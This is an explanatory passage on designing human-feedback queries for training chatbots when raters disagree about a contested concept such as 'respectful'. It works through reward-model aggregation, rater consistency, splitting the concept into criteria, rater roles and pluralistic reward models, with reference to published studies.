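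Now suppose one group values frankness over gentleness and the other values gentleness over frankness. The first group gives the curt reply B a 5 out of 5 and the flattering reply C a 1, and the second group does the reverse. B wins half of its comparisons with C, just as it would if everyone thought the two replies equally good. Half of B's ratings are 5 and half are 1, so its average is 3, the same as for a bland reply that everyone rates 3.

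| Situation | How often B beats C | Ratings of B, out of 5 | Share who call B respectful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, different thresholds | 100% | Half 4, half 2 (average 3) | 50% |
| Opposite weights on frankness and gentleness | 50% | Half 5, half 1 (average 3) | 50% |
| No dispute, and both replies are borderline | 50% | All 3 (average 3) | 50% |

B's average rating and its share of "yes" answers are the same in all three situations. The situations differ here in their full spread of ratings, but with real raters, carelessness also spreads the ratings out. Repeating the membership query with the same raters helps, because raters who belong to opposed groups will give the same verdict again, while raters who find B borderline will repeat their verdict only about half the time.

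Small panels can miss even a large disagreement. If raters are evenly split on an item, a panel of three will all agree 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), and a panel of five 6% of the time. If the split is 70 to 30, the figures rise to 37% and 17%. With one rater per item, disagreement can't appear.

Small panels can also make undisputed items look contested. Suppose 10% of items split people evenly and the other 90% have an undisputed answer that each rater misses 10% of the time. Three raters will disagree on 75% of the disputed items and 27% of the undisputed ones. Undisputed items are nine times as common, so about three quarters of the split votes will come from rater mistakes. A two-to-one vote is therefore a reason to ask more people about an item, but it isn't good evidence that the concept is contested.

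### What a reward model learns from a mixed group

Training a reward model can hide disagreement between raters that is visible in their raw answers. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. When no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the model scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average. When some raters strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was still 1.34 points. Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores would push it towards one side almost as firmly as if everyone had agreed.

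*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains which side a reward model favors when raters disagree. The paper defines "hidden context" as anything that affects raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity or what that rater means by "respectful". It proves that when hidden context affects the data, standard Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the share of people who prefer an output to another, averaged over all the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each output any score.

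Suppose 60% of raters care most about frankness and rank the replies A, B, D, C. They put the mocking reply D above the flattering reply C because D is at least truthful. The other 40% care most about gentleness and rank the replies A, C, B, D.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Preferred to D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0% | – | 60% | 100% | 53% |
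| C | 0% | 40% | – | 40% | 27% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 60% | – | 20% |

The model will score C above D, even though 60% of raters prefer D to C. If the developer removes reply B from the data, C's average falls to 20% and D's rises to 30%, so their order reverses even though no rater changed their mind. The scores of disputed replies can therefore depend on which other replies the developer included. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Borda count can even fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head.

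Slips do much less damage. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every output, the learned order matches the order of average quality under mild conditions. Ordinary carelessness adds roughly this kind of variation, but a dispute about frankness doesn't, because it moves B and C in opposite directions and barely affects A. So a training method that copes well with noisy raters may not cope with divided ones.

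### Asking the same rater again

People sometimes give very different answers when asked the same question again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a person who had given scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with an offer of help. They argue that some answers don't express genuine preferences. People may answer only because the form requires it (a "non-attitude"), build a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, or misunderstand the task.

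Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as preferences built on the spot. These figures don't show how common inconsistency is, because the sample contained only inconsistent answers. The categories also depend on judgement. They report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but they partly define a non-attitude by whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference.

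An inconsistent answer can also come from a rater who sees both sides. One person scored a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A rater who values both frankness and gentleness may accept reply C on Monday and reject it on Thursday. If a rater's answers change mostly on replies where the two values conflict, the developer should suspect ambivalence as well as carelessness.

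For this reason, removing inconsistent raters isn't a neutral way to clean the data. In PluriHarms, a data set in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of the link between consistency and higher scores may be an artefact, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But the filter could still remove more raters from one side of a dispute than from the other.

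Repeating a question also can't detect a stable difference in how raters understand it. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass a consistency check even though they are judging different qualities.

### Clarifying the rule and adding context

Whether such a difference counts as an error depends on what the raters were asked to do. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes projects that give raters detailed definitions from those that let raters interpret a term themselves. Developers treat disagreement as error in the first kind of project, but it may be what they want to study in the second. Bai and colleagues, for example, mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so we can't tell from a split vote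 in their data whether anyone broke an instruction.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) looked for misunderstandings in DICES, a data set of 350 chatbot conversations, each judged for safety by 123 people. For each person, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted the verdicts from features such as "the model changes the subject", then compared these rules with ones fitted to experts' verdicts. Some people had marked conversations unsafe because the user behaved badly, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response, a misunderstanding that better instructions should fix.

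Other people objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. Oesterling and colleagues class this as an ambiguity, because the policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough. But clarifying the policy would mean deciding whether a chatbot ought to object to such remarks, which is a question of values. They acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguous wording and a difference in values is often blurry.

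Agreement after a clarification can be misleading. If the form tells raters to ignore what a reply leaves out, their verdicts on C may converge even though half of them still think a respectful reply would mention the forecast. The developer should also ask raters whether they agree with the rule, because those who apply it but reject it still disagree with the others.

The test needs a control group because some raters will change their answers on a second attempt anyway. The developer can give half the raters the clarified rule and the other half the original form again. The same design can test whether missing context caused the disagreement. If a random half of the raters agree about C after being told that the user asked for frank comments, while the others remain split, missing context was the main cause.

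### Looking for stable groups

If raters still disagree after these tests, the developer can check whether the same people agree with each other across many items. Suppose each rater compares ten pairs of replies, each pair from a different prompt, with one reply frank but curt and the other gentle but evasive. A rater who chooses at random will pick the same type at least nine times only about 2% of the time. If half the raters nearly always choose frankness and the other half nearly always choose gentleness, there are two stable groups. The developer could not identify these groups from ten raters who each judged only one pair.

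*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to study annotator discretion, the freedom raters have to decide which output is better. GPT-4o judged which of two replies better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and human choices in those pairs showed which principles people tended to prioritize. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, rejecting cruelty ranked near the top and being helpful near the bottom.

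But Buyl and colleagues calculated one set of priorities for all the raters in a data set. If raters favor frankness over gentleness in half the cases where the two conflict, they may all be undecided, or they may be split into two firmly opposed groups. To tell which, a developer should calculate the rate for each rater separately.

Buyl and colleagues also found that people often chose against the principles even when none conflicted. This happened in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's data and in 14–20% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety data set. They call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. A single principle counted as a consensus if the other 20 were neutral, and GPT-4o may have misjudged that principle. The raters may also have made mistakes or cared about something the principles didn't cover.

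Grouping raters by age or education is a less direct test of whether a concept is contested than grouping them by how they answered. In one DICES conversation, the user claimed the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly, then changed the subject. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using such patterns to predict what an individual will think.

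If the data don't identify the raters, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues can still help detect that the concept may be contested. Their model predicts a range of scores for each reply, and a statistic called r² measures how much of the variation comes from differences between the replies. In one version of the model, r² was 0.89 for Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for their harmlessness comparisons. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two without indicating which question each rater had answered. However, a low r² isn't enough to show that the concept is contested, because raters' mistakes also lower it.

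### Asking for reasons

Stable groups may differ only in taste, so the developer also needs to know why they answer as they do. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyses VariErr, a data set with a useful design for this. Four people judged whether one sentence followed from the other in each of 500 pairs, and explained each answer. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

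A developer could use the same procedure for respectfulness. A rater who rejects their own earlier answer probably gave it by mistake. If raters accept each other's opposing answers as reasonable, the reply probably allows more than one reading. If they stand by their own answers and reject the others' reasons, they may be disputing the concept of respectfulness itself.

Chew and colleagues treat labelling as measurement and split the variance in these reviews by source. It was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between reviewers, 0.02 between the people who wrote the answers, and 0.23 between particular pairs of writer and reviewer. They conclude that a model in which each person has their own truth fits the task better than one with a single shared truth.

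The numbers don't clearly support this conclusion. In the paper's profile for individual truths, the variances for writers and for pairs are much larger than the variance for items, but here they are much smaller. The large variance between reviewers shows that some were stricter than others, which may reflect different thresholds rather than different meanings. Four people are also too few to show much about how people in general differ. Chew and colleagues caution that two people may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut.

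Raters' stated reasons can be unreliable too. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The developer can check a reason with the kind of small edit that Bary proposes. If raters say that C is disrespectful because it hides the flaw, the developer can add a sentence about the sales forecast and show the new version to similar raters who haven't seen the original. If most of them still say "no", they may object to the praise itself.

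To separate differences in taste from disputes, the form can include a question about whether someone who gave the opposite answer would be mistaken or have different preferences. A rater who finds effusive praise tiresome can easily accept that others enjoy it, but one who thinks flattery is disrespectful will say that the others are wrong.

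## Changing the questions when the concept is contested

Once the developer knows that raters disagree about what "respectful" means, the questions have to change. The new questions depend on why the raters' opinions matter.

### What the raters are there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, called extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters stand in for designers who have views about how the chatbot should behave but can't read every reply. Raters should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them freely. Under evidence, raters know something the designers don't, either about facts or about what a community believes. Under authority, raters' answers count because of who the raters are, much as a vote counts whether or not the voter is right. Coyne doubts that a lone crowdworker has any authority,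 but thinks a random and representative group can have it if the developer agrees to follow its decisions.

Suppose 60% of raters call reply B respectful and 40% don't. If the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgment, some of them have misjudged what the designers want, and the designers can resolve the disagreement with a one-sentence clarification. If the raters are evidence of what a community believes, the 60% is the finding. If they have the authority to decide, the majority may be a mandate to treat B as respectful.

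*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) draws a related distinction between prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply one belief, spelled out in the guidelines, so that a model can learn to apply it to new cases. Descriptive annotation encourages raters to give their own views, so the data set works like a survey. Röttger and colleagues advise developers to choose one and document the choice. Extension is plainly prescriptive, and evidence about a community's views is usually descriptive. Authority fits neither label well because the raters create the standard that other people will later apply.

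Published projects rarely state which role they have in mind. Coyne says that Ouyang and colleagues come closest, because they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and counted it against applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Yet their instructions told raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether raters should apply company policy, public opinion or their own convictions. Coyne's suggestion that such instructions may partly explain why raters so often disagree is plausible but untested.

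Some of the classifications are debatable. Coyne places Glaese and colleagues' rules for Sparrow under evidence, because whether a reply breaks a rule seems like a factual question. But DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, so the raters were also extending the researchers' judgement.

Mixing roles can do harm. A developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the designers can't then present the remaining answers as the public's view. Coyne warns that such a claim would appear to shift responsibility for the chatbot's behaviour onto the raters, while the developer keeps control.

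### A query design for each role

Coyne gives advice on choosing raters, wording questions and handling disagreement, but doesn't say which query format suits each role. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from the others.

| Role | Coyne's advice on raters and wording | Coyne's advice on disagreement | Query design that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who tend to judge as the designers do; "Which best fits company policy?" | Treat it as noise, and check answers against the designers' own | Membership queries about a written rule, with one or two raters per reply; designers rule on splits |
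| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge; "Given what you know, is this true?" | Usually take the majority answer | Membership queries about a factual criterion, with more experts on hard cases |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well; "Would the community find this offensive?" | Keep the percentages, and don't select raters for agreement | Membership queries about each rater's own view, with many raters per reply |
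| Authority | A random, representative group; "As a representative of the community, how would you weigh…?" | Decide what would be fair; majority rule is the usual starting point | Votes on general rules and weights instead of on single replies |

When a developer wants to learn a community's views, the wording of the question should depend on who answers it. Suppose 60% of people think B is respectful and everyone knows it. If the developer asks them whether most people would find B respectful, they will all say "yes", and the developer will see 100% agreement with no way to tell that 40% don't share that view. That wording suits a few well-informed observers. People in a representative sample should give their own views, because the developer can calculate the majority view from those.

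The right role depends mainly on the standard behind the question. Coyne recommends evidence from knowledgeable raters for medication doses, evidence of community standards for offensive language, extension for matters of style, and authority for whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election. Judging whether a reply is "respectful" involves several of these standards. Whether it mentions the flaw in the sales forecast is a matter of fact, whether "brave idea" sounds patronising depends on the community, and how warm the chatbot should be is largely a matter of style. Coyne's main recommendation is therefore to split such judgements into separate dimensions and choose the raters, instructions and aggregation method for each.

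### Naming the interpretation or splitting the concept

The easiest change is to state the interpretation in the question: "For this task, a respectful reply must mention any serious flaw in the user's plan. By that definition, is this reply respectful?" Raters who think kindness matters more can still apply the definition, and nearly all should answer "no" for reply C. This suits extension, where the designers are entitled to choose the interpretation. It is a mistake for the other roles, because the developer would be answering the question meant for the raters.

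Alternatively, the developer can ask about each part of the concept separately. For example, they could replace "Is this reply respectful?" with three membership queries: "Does the reply name the flaw in the forecast?", "Is it free of insult and mockery?", and "Is it warmly worded?" Raters who disagree about whether the reply is respectful can still give the same answers to all three.

The table shows this for two groups. The frank group, 60% of raters, weights the three criteria at 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The gentle group, the other 40%, weights them at 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. Each group scores a reply by adding up its weights for the criteria the reply meets, and calls the reply respectful if the score is at least 0.7.

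| Reply | Names the flaw | Free of mockery | Warmly worded | Score, frank group | Score, gentle group | Share who call it respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 0.85 | 0.60 | 60% |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.40 | 0.80 | 40% |
| D | Yes | No | No | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0% |

The raters agree on every narrower question. They disagree on the overall question for B and C, and the table shows that this disagreement comes entirely from the weights. A developer who had seen only the last column might have blamed careless raters or a vague form.

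### Asking for thresholds and weights

A difference in thresholds can change the overall answers too. If the gentle group's pass mark were 0.55, every rater would call B respectful, but the two groups would still disagree about whether B or C is better. The developer should therefore ask about thresholds and weights separately.

Questions about necessary conditions show what raters require before they apply a concept. When asked "Can a reply be respectful if it leaves out a serious flaw?", the frank group says "no" and the gentle group says "yes". Their answers are reversed for "Can a reply be respectful if it is curt?"

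Comparisons reveal how raters weigh the criteria if the developer chooses the pairs carefully. B and C are both free of mockery, so a rater who prefers B to C must weigh naming the flaw more than warmth. A rater who prefers D to C must weigh naming the flaw more than the other two criteria combined. The frank group makes both choices and the gentle group makes neither. The form can also ask raters to divide 100 points among the criteria, but people may not know their own weights, so the developer should check that the points predict their choices.

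Adding up weights may misdescribe how some raters judge replies, because many people consider a mocking reply disrespectful whatever else it does. The developer can test this by adding a mocking remark to reply A. If raters reject the edited reply, "free of mockery" is probably a requirement and needs no weight.

In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, a summary of their group's research, Shapira, Xiong and Singh likewise say that comparing outputs on one objective is easier than comparing them on all objectives at once. They add that a program can estimate the objectives' weights by observing which objective people choose to give a preference about. Such a design would let a rater say "C is warmer" without deciding whether C is better overall.

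### Whether splitting only moves the dispute

The raters who disagreed about reply B still split 60 to 40 after the question is changed, but they now disagree about how much frankness should count. Somebody can decide that question openly, and only has to do so once.

Under the old question, the dispute is decided separately for each prompt by whichever raters happen to see it. Suppose 60% of raters favour frankness, and the developer has 1,000 prompts, each with a frank but curt reply and a warm but evasive one. If the developer takes the majority vote of three random raters, the labels will favour the frank reply on about 650 prompts (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%) and the evasive reply on about 350. With separate criteria, the developer can set and publish one rule, for example that naming a serious flaw is required whenever a user asks for frank comments.

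Coyne answers the objection similarly, arguing that any process that ends in a single reward already weights the values against each other, so the problem of weights exists whether or not the developer splits the concept. Who should set the weights is another question about roles. The designers could set them, a survey could estimate the public's weights, or a representative group could vote.

Splitting has limits. Each added criterion is another chance for error (see the section on yes-or-no questions). A criterion can also be contested, as when some raters think C's empty praise belittles the user. And the criteria may leave out something people care about. The developer can check for this by also asking the overall question about a random sample of replies. If raters' own weights and their answers on the criteria don't predict their overall verdicts, the list is probably missing a criterion.

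### Collecting reasons and discussing cases

Raters can help find the missing criteria if the form includes a question about what they based their answers on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters normally don't record which guideline they applied to an item, and proposes storing the guidelines with the label. If the developer later changes the rule on praise, this record shows which labels were based on it, and raters need to reconsider only those.

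Reasons can also improve the rule itself. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a project that sorted tutors' remarks into 30 categories. Two education experts wrote the first definitions. Each week for six months, they labelled remarks independently, discussed their disagreements to reach consensus, and revised the definitions. They returned later to cases they couldn't resolve.

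He and colleagues then looked for a quicker way to improve the first set of definitions. Six language models labelled 6,595 remarks, and the experts gave feedback on points where the models disagreed, using three formats. In the first, the experts edited revisions that a language model had proposed. In the second, they answered general questions, such as what must be present for a category to apply and how it differs from a neighbouring one. In the third, they labelled 120 disputed remarks and explained each label. A language model used their answers to rewrite the definitions.

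To test each set of definitions, the six models used it to label 4,032 new remarks. Their labels matched the experts' agreed labels 53.4% of the time with the original definitions, 57.8% with those from the six-month process, 60.5% with those based on the best version of the general questions, and 64.9% with those based on labels and reasons. Giving the labels and reasons took each expert about 2.8 hours.

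He and colleagues conclude that this can shorten months of work to days. The comparison makes the quick method look better than it is, because the same two experts had already spent months on the project, produced the test labels, and brought what they had learned to the 120 remarks. They also used the three methods in the same order, with labels and reasons last. Still, the result suggests that judging a concrete case and explaining the judgment draws out knowledge that editing a definition does not. But tutoring categories are technical terms, and two colleagues can settle their meaning by agreement, which is much harder with a word like "respectful".

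For contested concepts, discussion is useful even if nobody changes sides. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) recommends that people share the reasons for their judgements as well as the judgements, and that organisers plan who hears which views. A rater who favours frank feedback may learn that one who favours gentle feedback also wants the flaw mentioned, but only after some encouragement. They could then agree on a criterion that neither had proposed.

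People may give in to a confident colleague. To guard against this, the developer can collect private answers before and after the discussion and keep both sets. New raters can then apply the revised definition. If they split as the participants first did, the discussion swayed the participants more than it clarified the question.

Whether raters should hold a discussion depends on their role. Discussion suits experts who are writing a rule, and it may suit a representative group before a vote. It would distort a survey of public opinion, because the public hasn't heard the discussion. Coyne criticises Bai and colleagues on similar grounds, for running a chat channel about hard cases while otherwise relying on crowdworkers' independent judgement.

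### Spending the budget when a split will last

The developer also has to change how the program chooses questions. If 60% of people call B respectful, the next random rater's answer will be about as hard to predict after 1,000 answers as after ten, so uncertainty sampling will keep choosing B.

More answers can reduce the uncertainty about the 60%. If the developer starts with no idea of the share, the first answer gives 0.28 bits of information about it, the eleventh about 0.06 and the 101st about 0.007. A sensible rule is to stop when the remaining margin of error could no longer change the decision. About 90 raters give a margin of 10 percentage points, which is just enough to distinguish a 60% majority from an even split. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 raters.

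The answers must come from different people. Suppose the developer can afford 1,000 answers to questions that ask raters to choose between frankness and warmth, and each rater always chooses the same side. If ten raters answer 100 questions each, the estimated share of people who favour frankness has a standard error of 15 percentage points. If 100 raters answer ten questions each, the standard error is 5 points. The number of raters determines the error here because each rater's later answers repeat the first.

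The program therefore needs a model of the raters as well as the replies. A simple one gives each rater r a weight w for frankness, so that the quality of a reply for that rater is

u = w_r × frankness + (1 − w_r) × warmth.

Ten well-chosen comparisons are usually enough to tell which side a rater is on. After that, there is little to gain from asking that rater another question of the same kind, though it may still be worth asking someone new. The query strategy should therefore choose the rater and the reply together, based on how much the answer would reveal about the rater's weight or the spread of weights in the population. This is unnecessary under extension, where two raters are enough to reveal a problem and the designers can then decide.

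Language models can cheaply identify the replies that need many raters. He et al. used disagreement among their six models to decide where experts should spend their time. This method could miss some disputes about respect, because models with similar training may all apply the same interpretation. Having a larger panel of people rate each reply in a random sample would show how often this happens.

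### Choosing the raters

When the answers are supposed to represent a population, choosing raters becomes a problem of survey design. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) recommends that developers define the target population, recruit by quotas, use several recruitment channels and correct for groups that remain too small. Suppose 80% of the raters are under 40, and half of them call B respectful, compared with 80% of the older raters. Overall, 56% of the raters call B respectful. If the population is evenly divided between the two age groups, giving the groups equal weight raises that share to 65%.

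Such corrections can't create information about people who are hardly in the sample or account for differences the developer didn't record. Few outsiders can check any of this for commercial models. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, after 2022, major developers virtually stopped reporting who their raters were or how they trained them.

A representative sample is also not always the best choice. Coyne distinguishes representation, which means matching the population's proportions, from diversity, which means including a wide range of people. Proportions matter when a developer wants to know the public's opinion of reply C, but ten people with unusual experiences may be more useful than another hundred typical users for finding ways a reply might hurt someone. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that members of a group often gain insight from experience, but membership doesn't guarantee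 that insight. Someone who has been refused a loan may notice a problem in reply B that people chosen only to fill a demographic quota would miss.

### What happens when training keeps the disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment on training with divided answers, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each read five chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated every reply on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. They then used direct preference optimization to train seven small and medium-sized models on the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' new replies from 0 to 1.

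The study prepared the same ratings in five ways to test how to handle disagreement. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| How the training data treated several ratings of one reply | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Used the average, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Used the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | −0.146 |
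| Kept only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, which makes this conclusion harder to accept. Averaging hides disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 give the same result as two ratings of 3. The advantage over majority voting may come from using how strongly people felt, which a majority vote ignores. With about three raters per reply and five options, many votes must also have been ties, which Ali and colleagues broke at random. This would explain why the majority rating did barely better than a single rater's.

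The poor result for full agreement has a simpler explanation. Raters gave different scores to about 85% of the 1,761 replies, which left only about 260 in this version. The 85% figure overstates how contested the qualities were, because a 4 and a 5 count as a disagreement.

Ali and colleagues also compared rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. Every participant saw the five-point scale. Ali and colleagues made the shorter versions afterwards by merging categories and, for the two-point version, removing the neutral answers, which left less data. The experiment therefore shows how discarding detail affects training, but not whether raters give better answers on a longer scale. It can't show how people would have answered a yes-or-no question, since those who chose "neutral" would have had to pick a side. The reported p-values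 for the five-point scale's advantage over the other two are nearly identical (0.0140 and 0.0141) even though one gap is more than twice the other, so one of them may be a misprint.

The measure of success is also limited. One language model rated the trained chatbots' outputs as less toxic, which is a good result, but toxicity ratings don't measure whether the chatbots reflected the views of people in the minority.

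Ali and colleagues say that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, which means men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower, a smaller difference than it sounds. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. But agreement was equally modest among women and among men (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so training one model per gender would leave most of the disagreement inside each group.

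### Several reward models instead of one

A single reward model can't represent a stable split, however much data it has. With the frank and gentle groups, B and D each beat C 60% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model that fits both results must give B and D the same quality. It then predicts that B beats D half the time, but everyone prefers B.

Shapira and colleagues describe an alternative that learns a set of reward functions, each with a share of the total. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two replies to a prompt, the combined share of the functions that prefer one reply equals the share of raters who prefer it. Here, two functions reproduce every percentage exactly. One has a 60% share and ranks the replies as the frank group does, and the other has a 40% share and ranks them as the gentle group does.

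The method needs only the overall percentages, not who gave which answer. Shapira and colleagues report that a small set of functions can be approximately calibrated, that a developer can remove extreme functions without losing this property, and that the learned functions match the observed percentages better than a single reward model does. The developer can then use each function to train a separate version of the chatbot, and either pick a version at random for each conversation, in proportion to the shares, or show the user several replies.

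Calibration, as defined, has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't distinguish mistakes from sincere judgments. If 5% of raters choose D over A by pressing the wrong button, a calibrated set must give 5% of its weight to functions that favour mockery, although removing extreme functions may help. Second, without rater identities, developers can't always tell from the percentages whether the same raters agree with each other from one prompt to the next, so they should record an anonymous identifier for each rater where they can.

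Picking a version at random would also serve the bicycle-shop owner badly. In 40% of conversations, the chatbot would follow the gentle group, and if it were choosing between B and C, it would hide the flaw from a user who had asked for frank comments. This would be bad advice even though it would match public opinion about respect.

### One standard or preserved disagreement

That cost is one reason to use a single standard. A chatbot has to send some reply, and users need to know roughly what to expect from it. A developer that chooses the standard is also clearly answerable for the results, which Coyne counts in favour of extension. Guidelines also let critics see the standard and object to a particular line. Not every minority view should influence the chatbot's behaviour, either. Fazelpour and Fleisher defend only disagreement that is relevant to the task.

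Xu and colleagues take the opposite position. They argue that the variety in people's answers, apart from plain errors such as misread instructions, reflects the variety of human values, and that developers should preserve it for its own sake, whether or not it improves performance. Their argument usefully counters the habit of treating every disagreement as noise, but they don't say how much a developer should give up to preserve a disagreement, or what a chatbot should do about one.

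Fazelpour and Fleisher's case is stronger because it depends on what people know. A majority vote can discard the answers of the few raters who understand a reply best. They cite moderation systems that wrongly flagged African American English as toxic and others that missed homophobic content. The best-informed raters can be outvoted even when a question has a correct answer, which is also a reason not to discard disagreement under a prescriptive rule.

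The case for one standard is mostly about how the chatbot behaves, while the case for preserving disagreement is mostly about what the developer records. Storing each rater's answers lets a developer apply a single standard later and change it if it proves wrong, which isn't possible if only the majority answer is stored. Partly for this reason, Xu and colleagues ask developers to release individual answers, and they note that the updated version of HelpSteer2 does so. Keeping the individual answers is worth the small cost of storage, except where designers are simply extending their own judgement.

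The dispute over the standard may matter less often than it seems to. Both groups rank reply A first because it names the flaw, avoids mockery and is warmly worded. If the chatbot can produce such a reply, the developer can train on it without deciding whether frankness or warmth counts for more. The developer needs to weigh the criteria against each other only for prompts where no available reply meets them all, and a representative group could realistically discuss and vote on those prompts.
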